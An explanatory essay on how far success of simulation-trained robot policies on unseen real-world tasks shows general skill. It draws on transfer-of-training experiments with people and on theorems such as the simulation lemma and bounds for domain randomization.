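# Transfer from simulated training to unseen real-world tasks as evidence of general skill

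## What the claim says and what a test of it must vary

An AI system can practise a physical task thousands of times in a simulator without breaking anything. Engineers can then test whether what it learned still works on real equipment, sometimes on a task that differs from the ones it practised. Some researchers and companies interpret success on an unfamiliar task as a sign of general skill, and a few interpret it as a sign that the system understands how the physical world works. How strongly success supports either interpretation depends on what changed between practice and test.

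Suppose a company wants a robot that rebuilds engines. Its engineers write a simulator, a program that uses approximate physics to compute what the robot's cameras would show and how the parts would move after each action. In the simulator, the robot practises on one type of engine, an inline four-cylinder petrol engine, which it must take apart, fit with new parts and put back together so that it runs. It is trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The training produces a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next action from what the robot observes. The engineers then stop the training, load the policy into a real robot in a workshop and give it a V6 diesel engine to rebuild.

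*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by its possible starting states, its instruction, and a rule for judging whether the robot's behaviour counts as success. Rebuilding a four-cylinder engine with a cracked piston ring is a task, and it is a training task if the system was trained on it. Tasks with a common goal and structure, such as rebuilding engines of one type, make up a task family. Rebuilding the V6 diesel belongs to a different family. The test is zero-shot if the system gets no training, fine-tuning (a further, usually shorter, round of training) or demonstrations on the diesel beforehand.

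### Four cells and two gaps

Moving from the simulated four-cylinder engine to the real diesel changes both the task and the environment. If the robot fails, nobody can tell from that trial which change caused the failure. Separating the two effects requires testing the robot on both engines, each in simulation and in the real world, which gives four conditions. The success rates below are invented.

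| | In the simulator | In the real workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Four-cylinder petrol engine (trained) | 90% | 70% |
| V6 diesel (new) | 60% | ? |

The robot loses 20 points along the top row, where only the setting changes (the reality gap), and 30 points down the left column, where only the task changes (the task gap). These two losses don't determine the result in the empty cell, so it has to be measured. If the losses added up, the robot would rebuild 40% of the real diesels. It might do much worse, because it would face an unfamiliar part and unfamiliar friction together, and the recoveries it practised on the old engine would no longer fit. It might also do better than 40% if one weakness, such as poor judgement of depth, causes both losses and so spoils the same attempts.

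The two gaps fit into one piece of mathematics. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses the contextual Markov decision process, in which every episode has a context *c* that is fixed from the first step to the last. The context can alter the reward, as when the goal changes, or the dynamics and the observations, as when a policy leaves simulation for reality. For the engines, *c* is a pair: which engine, and which world. Write J(engine, world) for the policy's expected success. Then

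reality gap = J(petrol, simulated) − J(petrol, real)

task gap = J(petrol, simulated) − J(diesel, simulated)

and a zero-shot test is one whose contexts do not overlap with the training contexts. The paper adds an assumption that the engine case breaks, namely that training and test contexts come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for a video game that generates its levels at random. A real diesel is not a random draw from a simulator full of petrol engines. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two situations apart, and they also warn against reading a gap on its own: a model that performs at chance in training and in testing has a gap of zero.

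*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the policy's resulting loss in performance. Here "reality gap" means the loss, which is the more common sense in discussions of transfer. The distinction still matters because the loss may be small either because the simulator is accurate or because the policy tolerates an inaccurate one, and only the second is a strength of the policy. A simulation of an engine can be inaccurate in many ways. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and parts wear, while simulators usually use rigid bodies and simplified contacts. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting these errors.

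*Physical AI* (2026) breaks the reality gap down further and gives a way to detect each component. Engineers can detect wrong dynamics, for example, by replaying the same commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses. A less obvious component is a false criterion of success, as when the simulator counts a part as fitted because it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. *Physical AI* also counts failures on unseen objects and tasks as part of the reality gap. That grouping may suit an engineer looking for faults, but it is bad for judging a claim about general skill because it hides the difference between the rows of the table.

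### What "zero-shot" leaves out

In image classification, "zero-shot" usually meant recognising object categories that were absent from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image-and-text model CLIP, widened the term to cover whole datasets the model had not trained on, as a stand-in for new tasks, though it noted that many popular datasets test robustness to a change in the images more than the ability to do a new task. In reinforcement learning, Kirk and colleagues rule out any further training in the test environments and any data from them. They still treat the term as covering a class of problems, and ask each study to specify which one it tackles.

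Robotics papers differ on what counts as zero-shot generalization. Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, use the term for training a policy in simulation and running it in the real world without fine-tuning. The research institute Ai2 defines "zero-shot sim-to-real transfer" in much the same way. Neither definition requires a new task. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, mean success in situations that the training data never covered, and treat the move out of simulation as a separate obstacle. Suppose a robot learns to rebuild a petrol engine in simulation. It would meet Díez and Aznar's standard by rebuilding the same engine in a real workshop, and it could meet Felix and Yanase's by rebuilding a diesel engine in the simulator. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training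 Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, test both trained and new tasks, in simulation and on a real robot. They apply the term both to new tasks in simulation and to trained tasks on a real robot.

"Unseen" can also have narrower meanings. In *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), every robot and every task appears in training, and only a particular pairing of the two is missing. For the robotics company Skild AI, the unseen element is the robot's body.

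A robot can still get help under a strict ban on training. A policy that takes its whole history as input can adapt during an attempt, for instance after encountering a left-handed thread. In some of the tests in *π0.7* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose robot model, a person talks the robot through an unfamiliar job step by step, with no demonstration. Both may count as zero-shot, but they are not equally strong evidence, so a study of the diesel would have to state whether the robot had a manual, a coach, or a memory of earlier attempts.

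### A ladder of novelty

The new task can differ slightly or greatly from the training tasks. The steps below are one possible progression for a policy trained on one model of four-cylinder petrol engine.

1. Another copy of the same engine. The robot can reuse nearly everything, including the order of work and most of the movements. It has to correct for wear, dirt and the odd seized bolt.
2. Another model of the same type. The order of work mostly survives, but bolt positions, clearances and tightening torques do not.
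3. Another engine type, such as the V6 diesel. The plan has to change: there are two cylinder heads in place of one, no spark plugs, and fuel injection that needs its own timing. Operations carry over, such as slackening head bolts in stages, cleaning a sealing surface or fitting a piston.
4. A gearbox or a pump. There is no combustion and there are no pistons of the familiar kind, though there are still bearings, seals, shims and fasteners, and it still pays to lay the parts out in the order in which they came off.
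5. An unrelated repair, such as rehanging a door. What is left to reuse is very general: inspect before acting, check the result, undo a step that went wrong.

A useful criterion for placing a test on such a ladder, from Gao and colleagues, is whether an expert would have to act differently. Painting the engine block another colour changes what the camera records, and rewording the work order changes the instruction, but an expert would make the same movements as before. A seized bolt may look like any other bolt, but it requires different behaviour. A test can catch a policy that replays old movements only if the behaviour has to change. Gao and colleagues' taxonomy mostly deals with short tasks and one change at a time, whereas working on a new engine type is a long task with dozens of changes.

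Existing robot benchmarks also divide generalization into levels. The one in *Towards Generalizable Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation* (2024) starts with new placements of known objects, then moves to new rigid objects, new objects with moving joints, and finally long tasks that combine several learned actions. *Towards Generalizable Zero-Shot Manipulation via Translating Human Interaction Plans* (2023) argues that robot-learning papers define generalization inconsistently, and grades it as mild, standard or strong, where "strong" requires an object category or a skill that was absent from training. Whether a test qualifies as strong therefore depends on how broad the categories are. After training on petrol engines, a diesel is a strong test only if the two count as separate categories rather than as instances of "engine".

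My ordering of the rungs, like anyone's, is a guess about what the tasks share.

Working on a gearbox full of bearings and shims may require more of the movements practised on the engine used in training than working on a diesel's injection system does. A careful test would therefore list the steps the tasks share rather than rely on the names of the machines.

### Robustness, skill and understanding

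Suppose the robot rebuilds the diesel. The weakest claim is that its policy is robust, meaning that it keeps doing what it learned when friction, lighting or tolerances differ from those in training. Robustness predicts success on other copies of the petrol engine in a real workshop, and perhaps on close models, but not on the diesel, where the learned order of work is wrong.

A stronger claim is that the policy has a reusable skill, meaning that it can rearrange operations it has practised to suit a different machine. If so, the robot should succeed on the diesel, but do well on the steps that have a counterpart in training and badly on those that have none, such as setting the injection timing. It should also cope when familiar steps come in an unfamiliar order, which we would have no reason to expect from robustness alone. Skild AI argues for something like this when it writes that its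 model, which has to control very different robot bodies, "cannot cheat by memorizing". A policy cannot control a new body by replaying one body's movements, but it could still blend responses from the many bodies in its training, and that would be robustness over a wide range.

The strongest claim is that the system understands the world in general. One precise version is that it has a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the results of its actions, and that this model stays accurate far beyond the practised tasks. The CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations*, which announces a training method called Sim2Reason, points toward this claim by suggesting that learning from simulation could help robots understand the physical world. For the engine robot, the claim makes three predictions that do not follow from its having only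 a stock of reusable operations. The robot should foresee, without trying it, that a cylinder head tightened from one side only will leak. It should be able to work out why a rebuilt engine turns over but will not start. And the simulated training should improve its work on the door.

If a robot rebuilds a diesel engine, the result fits the skill claim as well as the understanding claim, so it cannot favour understanding over skill. A test that could do so must include tasks that reusable operations alone cannot complete. Failure on those tasks is also hard to interpret, since a robot might correctly predict what a bolt will do and still be too clumsy to turn it.

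### When is a task unseen?

If engineers train a policy from scratch, entirely in a simulator, they can list every engine it was trained on. Many recent robot systems start instead from a model pretrained on text and images from the internet. That data may include the diesel's workshop manual, forum threads about its injection pump and hours of video of mechanics rebuilding it, in which case the model was trained on information about the diesel even though the simulator never included it.

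Exposure is also a matter of degree. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that the "zero-shot" performance of image-and-text models on a concept rises with the logarithm of how often that concept occurs in their pretraining data. Even if a best-selling diesel and an obscure one are both missing from the simulator, a pretrained model may have seen the best-selling one more often.

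Large collections of robot data raise the same difficulty. *π0.7* states that its dataset holds so many scenes and behaviours that its developers cannot be certain which tasks are unseen, since a related skill may appear under another label or as part of another task. For example, The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the developers searched the training data for the task of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer and found two related episodes. The paper argues that "remixing" known behaviours is the essence of compositional generalization, and that the practical benefit is much the same whether a behaviour is new or a new combination of old parts. That is surely right for a workshop owner, but remixing is what the skill claim predicts, and it gives no extra support to the claim of general understanding.

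A partial remedy is to run the same four cells on the base model, the model before simulated training. Any ability the base model already has did not come from the simulator. But improvement over the base model is also ambiguous. The system may have learned a good deal about rebuilding engines from the simulated training, or it may have learned only to steer a pair of robot arms and drawn the rest from manuals in its pretraining data. It would be able to rebuild a diesel engine in either case, so telling the two apart requires testing it on an engine that no manual or video describes.

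## Experiments on people who train in simulators

Psychologists began to measure transfer in people around 1900, when many teachers believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind as a whole. If the teachers were right, practice at one task should help with any other task that uses the same faculty, such as attention or judgement. Later, air forces and maintenance schools wanted to know how far hours in a simulator could replace hours on a real machine.

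### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth, in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), tested the teachers' belief on a small scale. Six people each estimated the areas of a set of paper shapes by eye, with three reference squares in view. The set included 13 rectangles of almost the same proportions and 27 triangles, circles and irregular figures, all between 20 and 90 square centimetres. The participants then practised on rectangles only for one to two thousand trials, guessing an area and checking the true value each time. Afterwards they judged the original set again without checking the true values.

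The table gives each person's average error after practice divided by the error before it, so a figure below 1 means improvement.

| Person | Rectangles like those in practice | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Be. | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Br. | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| J. W. | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| W. | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| E. B. | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Five of the six did better on rectangles than on the other shapes. W. cut the error on rectangles by about three quarters and became slightly worse at everything else. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads from one task to another only where the two share "identical elements". They explained the exception, Be., in the same way. Be. had discovered during practice a constant tendency to err in one direction, and the habit of correcting for it worked as well on a circle as on a rectangle.

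They also found that the skill was narrow even within the practice set. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten judgements of each size, one such jump could be luck, but four of the six series they examined had too many to explain by chance. People seemed to have learned particular sizes rather than how to judge area in general.

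The experiment had only six participants and no comparison group that took the test twice without practising in between. The theory is also hard to test, because Thorndike and Woodworth allowed an idea to count as an element, such as the thought that "this circle is about as big as that rectangle". Some shared element can then be found in almost any successful transfer, so the theory can predict transfer only if somebody lists the elements before the test.

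*Refraction of light in water* (Glessmer, 2016) describes a study that Charles Judd published in 1908, in which children threw darts at a target under water. Light bends where water meets air, so anyone who aims at where the target appears to be misses. Half of the children also had lessons on refraction. Both groups did equally well during practice, but when the depth of the water changed, the children who understood refraction did much better.

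Practice at hitting an underwater target at one depth teaches a correction, such as "aim a hand's width nearer". From the same viewing angle, the correction needed grows in proportion to the depth, so the learned one is wrong at any other depth. A child who knows why the target seems displaced can work out which way to adjust. Judd published few figures. *Transfer of Training in Learning to Hit a Submerged Target* (Hendrickson and Schroeder, 1941) provides better evidence, from a test of the same idea with air guns. Boys who had read an explanation of refraction needed fewer shots to learn each depth, though the advantage was modest.

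Judd and Thorndike no longer disagree if the principle of refraction counts as an identical element, since it holds at both depths. But the principle is a different kind of element from a practised movement, because it also applies at depths where nobody has practised. For the engine robot, the equivalent would be knowing why a mechanic tightens head bolts in stages, rather than the sequence for one cylinder head.

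Shared elements can also do harm. *A Review of the Literature on Training Simulators* (Su, 1984) summarises Charles Osgood's 1949 work relating transfer to the similarity of stimuli and responses. Earlier practice helps when a new situation looks different but calls for the same response, and interferes when the situation looks the same but calls for a different one. For example, a diesel injector that resembled a spark plug could lead a robot trained on spark plugs to make an error that an untrained robot wouldn't make.

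### Savings and first attempts

The usual experiment on simulators, as Su describes it, compares two groups. One trains in the simulator and then on the real machine, while a control group trains only on the real machine. Both continue until they reach a fixed standard. If *c* is the time the control group needs on the real machine and *e* is the time the simulator group needs there, then

percent transfer = 100 × (c − e) / c

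Suppose the control group needs 10 hours on the real machine, and a group that has already spent 5 hours in the simulator needs 7. Percent transfer is 100 × (10 − 7)/10, or 30%. The figure would be the same if the second group had spent 500 hours in the simulator, which is why the aviation psychologist Stanley Roscoe proposed in 1971 to divide the saving by *t*, the time spent in the simulator:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (c − e) / t

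Here the ratio is (10 − 7)/5 = 0.6, so each hour in the simulator saved 36 minutes on the real machine. The simulator group trained for 12 hours in total, two more than the control group. A flying school still saves money if an hour in the simulator costs less than 60% of an hour in the air.

A machine can score perfectly on percent transfer and close to zero on the effectiveness ratio. Suppose a policy practises for 100,000 simulated hours and then meets the standard on a real engine at once, while a policy without that practice needs 10 hours of real training. Percent transfer is 100%, and the effectiveness ratio is 0.0001. An engineer with cheap computing power may not care about the low ratio, but it matters when comparing the policy with a human apprentice, because it shows how much practice the result took.

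Both measures describe savings in later learning. A zero-shot test measures something else, the quality of the first attempt, and there are formulas for that too. Su gives several from the psychologist Max Hammerton, of which the most useful here is

percent retained = 100 × (C − T) / (C − S)

where *C* is the control group's error score on its first real attempt, *S* is its score once performance has settled, and *T* is the simulator group's score on its first real attempt. If untrained people make 20 mistakes on their first engine and eventually settle at 4, and people fresh from the simulator make 12, the simulator has given them (20 − 12)/(20 − 4), or half, of what experience would. All three scores come from the real machine. Hammerton had another formula that used scores from the simulator, and it can flatter a simulator whose task is harder than the real one. Researchers have since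 devised a normalized transfer score for AI systems.

Hammerton noted that high savings do not imply a good first attempt, or vice versa. A trainee might fumble the first real engine because the tools feel strange, then learn the rest in half the usual time. Thorndike and Woodworth warned in 1901 that their experiments measured ability in a single test, and that training might leave this ability unchanged while making later improvement faster. A robot that fails on its first diesel engine may therefore still have learned something useful from the petrol engines. To find out, engineers would have to let it practise on the diesel and compare its progress with that of a robot that had not trained in the simulator.

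### Finding faults in real engines

The human experiments closest to the engine example concern fault-finding. *Computer Simulations in Fault Diagnosis Training* (Johnson, 1980) studied the transfer of learning from simulation to live equipment. *Training Maintenance Technicians for Troubleshooting* (Johnson and Rouse, 1982) then reported two experiments in which aircraft maintenance trainees looked for faults in real aircraft engines after different kinds of preparation.

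Johnson and Rouse ran two experiments in which trainees had to find faults in live engines after different kinds of training. In the first, one group practised on an abstract simulation, a network of connected components that didn't look like an engine, and worked out from the outputs which component had failed. Another group used a simulation of particular systems, with readings to check and parts to test, and a third had conventional instruction. The conventionally taught trainees did best on the live engines. In the second experiment, trainees who took a course combining the two simulations did about as well on the live engines as those with conventional teaching.

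That is a respectable result for simulations that looked little like an engine. Percent transfer can't be calculated from it, however, because the comparison group had also received good training. A conventional course can also teach students the same faults that appear in the test, which raises their scores without making them better at unfamiliar ones.

Researchers disagreed about whether an experiment of this sort makes sense. Su reports that Duncan and Shepherd regarded each fault as a separate task that needs its own training. Real faults are rare and irregular, so nobody can wait for a particular pump to fail to see whether the trainee copes. Johnson and Rouse treated fault-finding as one general ability, which any sample of faults can test. An employer can use a trainee's success on ten faults to judge how they might handle an eleventh only if Johnson and Rouse are right.

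One way to test for general skill is to train people on some faults and test them on others. In 1977, Shepherd and colleagues trained people on eight faults in a simulator, then tested them on eight others in the same simulator. In the terms used for the engine robot, they measured the task gap without the reality gap. Using only a simulator made the experiment inexpensive and safe, but it also meant the experiment could not show how the trainees would do on real equipment.

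The simulator's realism mattered less than most people expected. Su cites a 1966 comparison in which an inexpensive cockpit mock-up made from photographs trained people about as well as an elaborate device. In a 1978 study of flight simulators, extra realism gave novices too much information and made the training worse. Su's review suggests that realism matters little for learning procedures or diagnostic methods and more for hand-eye skills. People's impressions of realism are also an unreliable guide to a simulator's worth. When pilots rated an F-4 fighter simulator, 68% of the inexperienced pilots called it excellent, compared with 28% of the experienced ones.

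### Knowledge that people do not use

A trainee can also know what a new task requires and still fail it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a patient with a tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

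Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. In one experiment, about nine in ten students solved the tumour problem when the experimenter told them that a story they had read might help. Without the hint, about one in five did.

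By a rough estimate, only one student in eight saw the connection without a hint, although nearly all of them could use it once somebody pointed it out. The estimate assumes that students who notice the story's relevance solve the puzzle 90% of the time, and that those who don't notice solve it 10% of the time, like people who never read the story. If *n* is the share who notice without a hint, then 0.9*n* + 0.1(1 − *n*) = 0.2, so *n* is about 0.13.

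The comparison is informative because the hint showed them where to look without giving any information about rays or tumours. An equivalent hint for the engine robot would be that the diesel's head bolts behave like the ones it has practised on. If the robot then succeeded where it had failed before, it already had the relevant skill but hadn't used it. Success would show much less if the hint gave the tightening sequence. A policy that accepts no instructions can't use a hint, so its failures don't show whether it lacked the skill or didn't use it.

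### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer "near" when the new task resembles the practised one and "far" when it does not. For decades they used these words loosely, so one researcher could call a result near and another call it far. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) proposed a taxonomy that classifies the content of a transfer separately from its context.

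On content, they ask whether the person learned a specific procedure, a way of representing a problem or a general principle, and whether the test measures speed, accuracy or the choice of approach. They also ask how much the person must remember unprompted. Someone may only have to carry out a method on request, or may have to recognise that it applies or recall it from scratch. Gick and Holyoak's hint removed most of the need to remember unprompted.

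Context has six dimensions, and a task can be near on some and far on others. The examples here are about a hypothetical mechanic who has learned to rebuild a petrol engine.

| Dimension | A near test | A far test |
|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | Another petrol engine | A sewing machine |
| Physical setting | The same workshop | A lay-by in the rain |
| Time | The same afternoon | Two years later |
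| Purpose | Another exercise | A paying customer's car |
| Social setting | Alone, as in practice | In a team |
| Form of the task | Hands-on, as in practice | A written exam |

Moving from simulation to a workshop changes the physical setting and, for a person who practised on a screen, the form of the task. Replacing the petrol engine with a diesel slightly changes the field of knowledge. The two gaps in the engine test therefore fall on different dimensions, and a result can be impressive on one and ordinary on the other. The time between training and testing hardly matters for a policy whose training has stopped, because it does not forget.

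The largest body of evidence on how often far transfer happens comes from attempts to make people generally smarter by teaching them chess or music, or by training their working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled studies of chess lessons in schools and found that children who took the lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more than comparison children on tests of school subjects and cognitive ability. *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) found a gain of 0.46 standard deviations on other memory tasks but only 0.12 on more distant skills.

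Even these modest figures for far transfer are probably too high. Many of the studies used a passive control group, children who carried on as usual. The chess players got a new activity, an enthusiastic teacher and the expectation of improvement, any of which can raise test scores. An active control group gets something equally new, such as draughts lessons, so that the difference between the groups reflects chess itself. Far-transfer effects shrink towards zero in studies with active controls. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many earlier meta-analyses. After correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, it found an overall far-transfer effect of about zero, though near transfer remained.

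### From trainees to machines

The chess studies are a reason to doubt that practice on engines improves a robot's abilities across the board, down to its handling of a door hinge. The robot might still transfer a skill from petrol engines to diesels, which is fairly near transfer on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions and something people manage routinely. The doubt about general improvement is only a starting point, because a few months of chess lessons make a small difference to a child's already well-developed mind, whereas simulated training may supply most of what a policy ever learns. Experiments on machines are needed to find out what effect that has.

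An abstract network of components could help Johnson and Rouse's trainees because they already knew what an engine was, how to hold a spanner and which parts would be hot. The simulation only had to teach them how to search for faults. A policy trained from scratch starts without this knowledge, so the finding that crude simulators can work well for people gives no reason to think they will work for robots. A base model pretrained on text and video is somewhere in between, since it may have learned the order of work but not how much force strips a thread.

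Success may also be weaker evidence of understanding in a policy trained in simulation than in a person. When a mechanic who has rebuilt thirty petrol engines then rebuilds a diesel, an onlooker reasonably credits the mechanic with understanding, partly because thirty engines are too few to have covered every situation by rote. A policy may have made millions of attempts on engines with randomly altered parts, so it might already have met something close to each step of the diesel job.

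The methods of these experiments carry over to robots better than any of the findings. Flight instructors often couldn't form a control group, because nobody would let an untrained person fly an advanced aircraft, but robot engineers can copy a base model freely. They could also adopt the active control group from these experiments by training one copy on simulated engines and another for just as long on an unrelated job with the same arms, such as folding laundry. Both copies would learn to steer the arms, so if the engine-trained copy then did better on a real diesel engine, general practice with the arms could not explain the difference.

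## What mathematics says about when training carries over

Researchers have proved several theorems about when a policy trained under one set of conditions will work under another. Some give an upper bound on the loss that an inaccurate simulator can cause, and others deal with a change of task. All of them assume that training and test have something in common, so a theorem applies to the engine robot only if a petrol engine in a simulator and a diesel engine in a workshop meet its assumptions.

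### Training contexts and test contexts

So far the context of an engine test has been a pair, an engine and a world. The definition that Kirk and colleagues give also allows finer details, such as the friction in the threads or the lighting. A researcher picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, each with a probability distribution. If R(π, *c*) is the total reward that policy π can expect in context *c*, then

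generalization gap = average R(π, *c*) over training contexts − average R(π, *c*) over test contexts

On Procgen, a suite of video games that generate their levels from random seeds, researchers usually train on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels. The reality gap and the task gap are special cases in which the training and test sets differ only in the world or only in the engine.

The gap can mislead if the test contexts are easier than the training contexts, because a policy that generalizes badly may then show no gap. The size of the gap also means little when the two jobs are scored differently, as they might be if a diesel rebuild has more steps.

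Test contexts also differ in where they lie relative to the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues imagine a policy that trains in two kinds of simulation, one where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and another where gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1.

| Friction in the test | Gravity in the test | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation: the policy has met this combination |
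| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation: it has met both values, but never together |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation: friction is lower than any it has met |

Engine type is harder to place because its values have no order, so nothing lies halfway between petrol and diesel. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation along an unordered factor as the hardest case and see no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to handle values absent from training.

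The training set determines whether the V6 diesel is such a case. A robot that trained on a four-cylinder petrol engine, a V6 petrol engine and a four-cylinder diesel has already worked with both the V6 layout and diesel, so only the combination is new. If the robot trained only on the four-cylinder petrol engine, both the layout and the fuel are new. Two companies could therefore report the same success on the V6 diesel even though their robots faced tests of very different difficulty.

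### The simulation lemma

The best-known result on imperfect simulators is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real world. Lobel and Parr restate the lemma and prove a sharper version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

Suppose the policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ^*t* of its face value. With a discount γ of 0.99, the most it can earn is 1/(1 − γ), or 100. The simulator's error, ε, compares the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to each possible next state. For any one situation, add up the absolute differences; ε is an upper limit on that sum across all situations. An ε of 0.02 means that the simulator misplaces at most 1% of the probability, since each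 misplaced part counts once where it is missing and once where it is extra. If both worlds give the same rewards, the lemma states that

|real value − simulated value| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

The term is squared because a factor of about 100 enters the calculation twice. When ε is 0.001, the chance that reality departs from the simulation is at most 0.0005 at each step. A departure can reduce future reward by at most about 100 points, and the discount makes about 100 steps count. Multiplying 0.0005 by 100 and by 100 gives 5.

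At an ε of 0.02 the bound is 99 out of 100, and at 0.04 it is 198, which is more than the robot could lose. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to double counting. The usual proof charges for a new error at every step, even if the robot has already gone wrong and has nothing left to lose. They instead track how much the simulated and real distributions of states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to

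|real value − simulated value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

| Simulator error ε | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.04 | 198 | 66.4 |

Nobody can improve on the new bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of worlds that reaches it exactly. In the engine example, suppose a policy earns full reward forever in the simulator, but each step in the real workshop carries a 1% chance of shearing a bolt and ending the job. The expected reward falls from 100 to about 50.

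Still, the actual loss may be far below the bound of 50. The error limit has to hold in every situation, including those the policy never enters, and the bound assumes that every error leads to a state with no reward and no way out. Most mistakes in a workshop are milder. If the real robot sometimes drops a bolt that the simulated one would have held, and needs five steps to pick it up, it loses about 5 points per error instead of 100. With a 1% chance of an error at each of about 100 steps, the expected loss is about 5, although ε is still 0.02. A high bound therefore doesn't show that transfer will fail, though a low one would guarantee that the loss is small.

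Training selects the policy that scores best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the bound, because the selected policy's simulated score may be too high and a better policy's score too low. For simulators learned from recorded data, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with an extra term, which grows as the new policy's behaviour departs from the recorded behaviour. For example, a simulator fitted to recordings of careful mechanics may predict very inaccurately what happens when a robot yanks a fuel line.

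*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the loss into two kinds of error, which could help engineers find its source. "Response error" arises when the simulator gives the wrong reward for what the policy does in its actual situation. "State-displacement error" arises when earlier mistakes have put the policy in a different situation from the one the simulator predicted. Modelling a gasket better might fix a response error at the gasket, but a displacement error may have started twenty steps earlier with a badly seated bolt.

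The discussion so far covers only the reality gap. The full lemma also has a term for differences in reward, and a new task can change the reward completely. The bound then equals the maximum of 100, so it rules out no possible result. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) compares methods designed for new rewards. These methods learn representations in advance so that a system can respond to a new goal without more training. A diesel changes both the goal and how the parts behave.

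### Randomized simulators and memory

Engineers rarely know the friction in a real thread, so many use domain randomization, which means training a policy in many simulators with different settings. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses why this can work without any real-world training. In the paper's model, each training episode runs in one of *M* simulators, chosen at random and not identified to the policy. Training then finds the policy with the best average result. The paper compares that policy's real-world performance with the best that any policy could achieve in the real world, not with its own performance in simulation.

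For a job of *H* steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the worst possible shortfall is *H*. Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall grows only about as fast as the square root of *H*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that would be 10 points in a job of 100 steps and 100 points in a job of 10,000, so the share lost falls from 10% to 1%. If every two simulators differ by at least δ in how they respond to some action, the shortfall grows only as a power of the logarithm of *H*. Halving δ multiplies this second bound by about 16, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the simulators become more alike.

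The policy needs a memory to achieve this. Suppose half of the simulated engines have ordinary threads and half have left-handed threads, and the robot can't see which it has. It makes 100 turns, earning a point for each turn in the right direction. Without memory, it has to treat every turn like the first, so it averages 50 points across the two kinds of engine whatever it does. With memory, it can guess once, check whether the bolt loosened, and get the other 99 turns right, for an average of 99.5. Randomization makes checking useful, since a robot trained only on ordinary threads would gain nothing from it.

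The proof uses the same idea. Chen and colleagues construct a policy that gathers evidence about which simulator it is in and then acts accordingly, and show that it loses at most some amount *C* in any simulator. The policy that domain randomization finds has the best average, so its average loss is also at most *C*, and its total loss across *M* simulators is at most *M* × *C*. Even if all of that loss fell in one simulator, it could not exceed *M* × *C*. The guarantee therefore weakens as engineers add simulators.

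The guarantee also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average. Chen and colleagues point out that a mechanical arm can move back to an earlier position in constant time. An engine rebuild can easily break the assumption, however, because a robot cannot undo damage such as a cracked cylinder head. If the first wrong turn in the example stripped the thread, the robot would learn the right direction too late. Chen and colleagues show that without the assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to *H*, which makes the guarantee worthless.

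Another assumption is that one of the simulators matches the real world exactly. Settings such as friction can take infinitely many values, so for these Chen and colleagues require only that some simulators come close and that the policy's performance changes smoothly near the real settings. Their bound then divides by the chance that a randomly drawn simulator is close to reality. If engineers widen the range of friction tenfold to be sure of including the true value, a close draw becomes ten times rarer and the bound ten times worse.

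*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later tightened the bound for distinct simulators, so that it grows with the logarithm of *H* instead of its cube. The bound still grows with the cube of *M*, the number of simulators, so doubling *M* multiplies it by at least eight.

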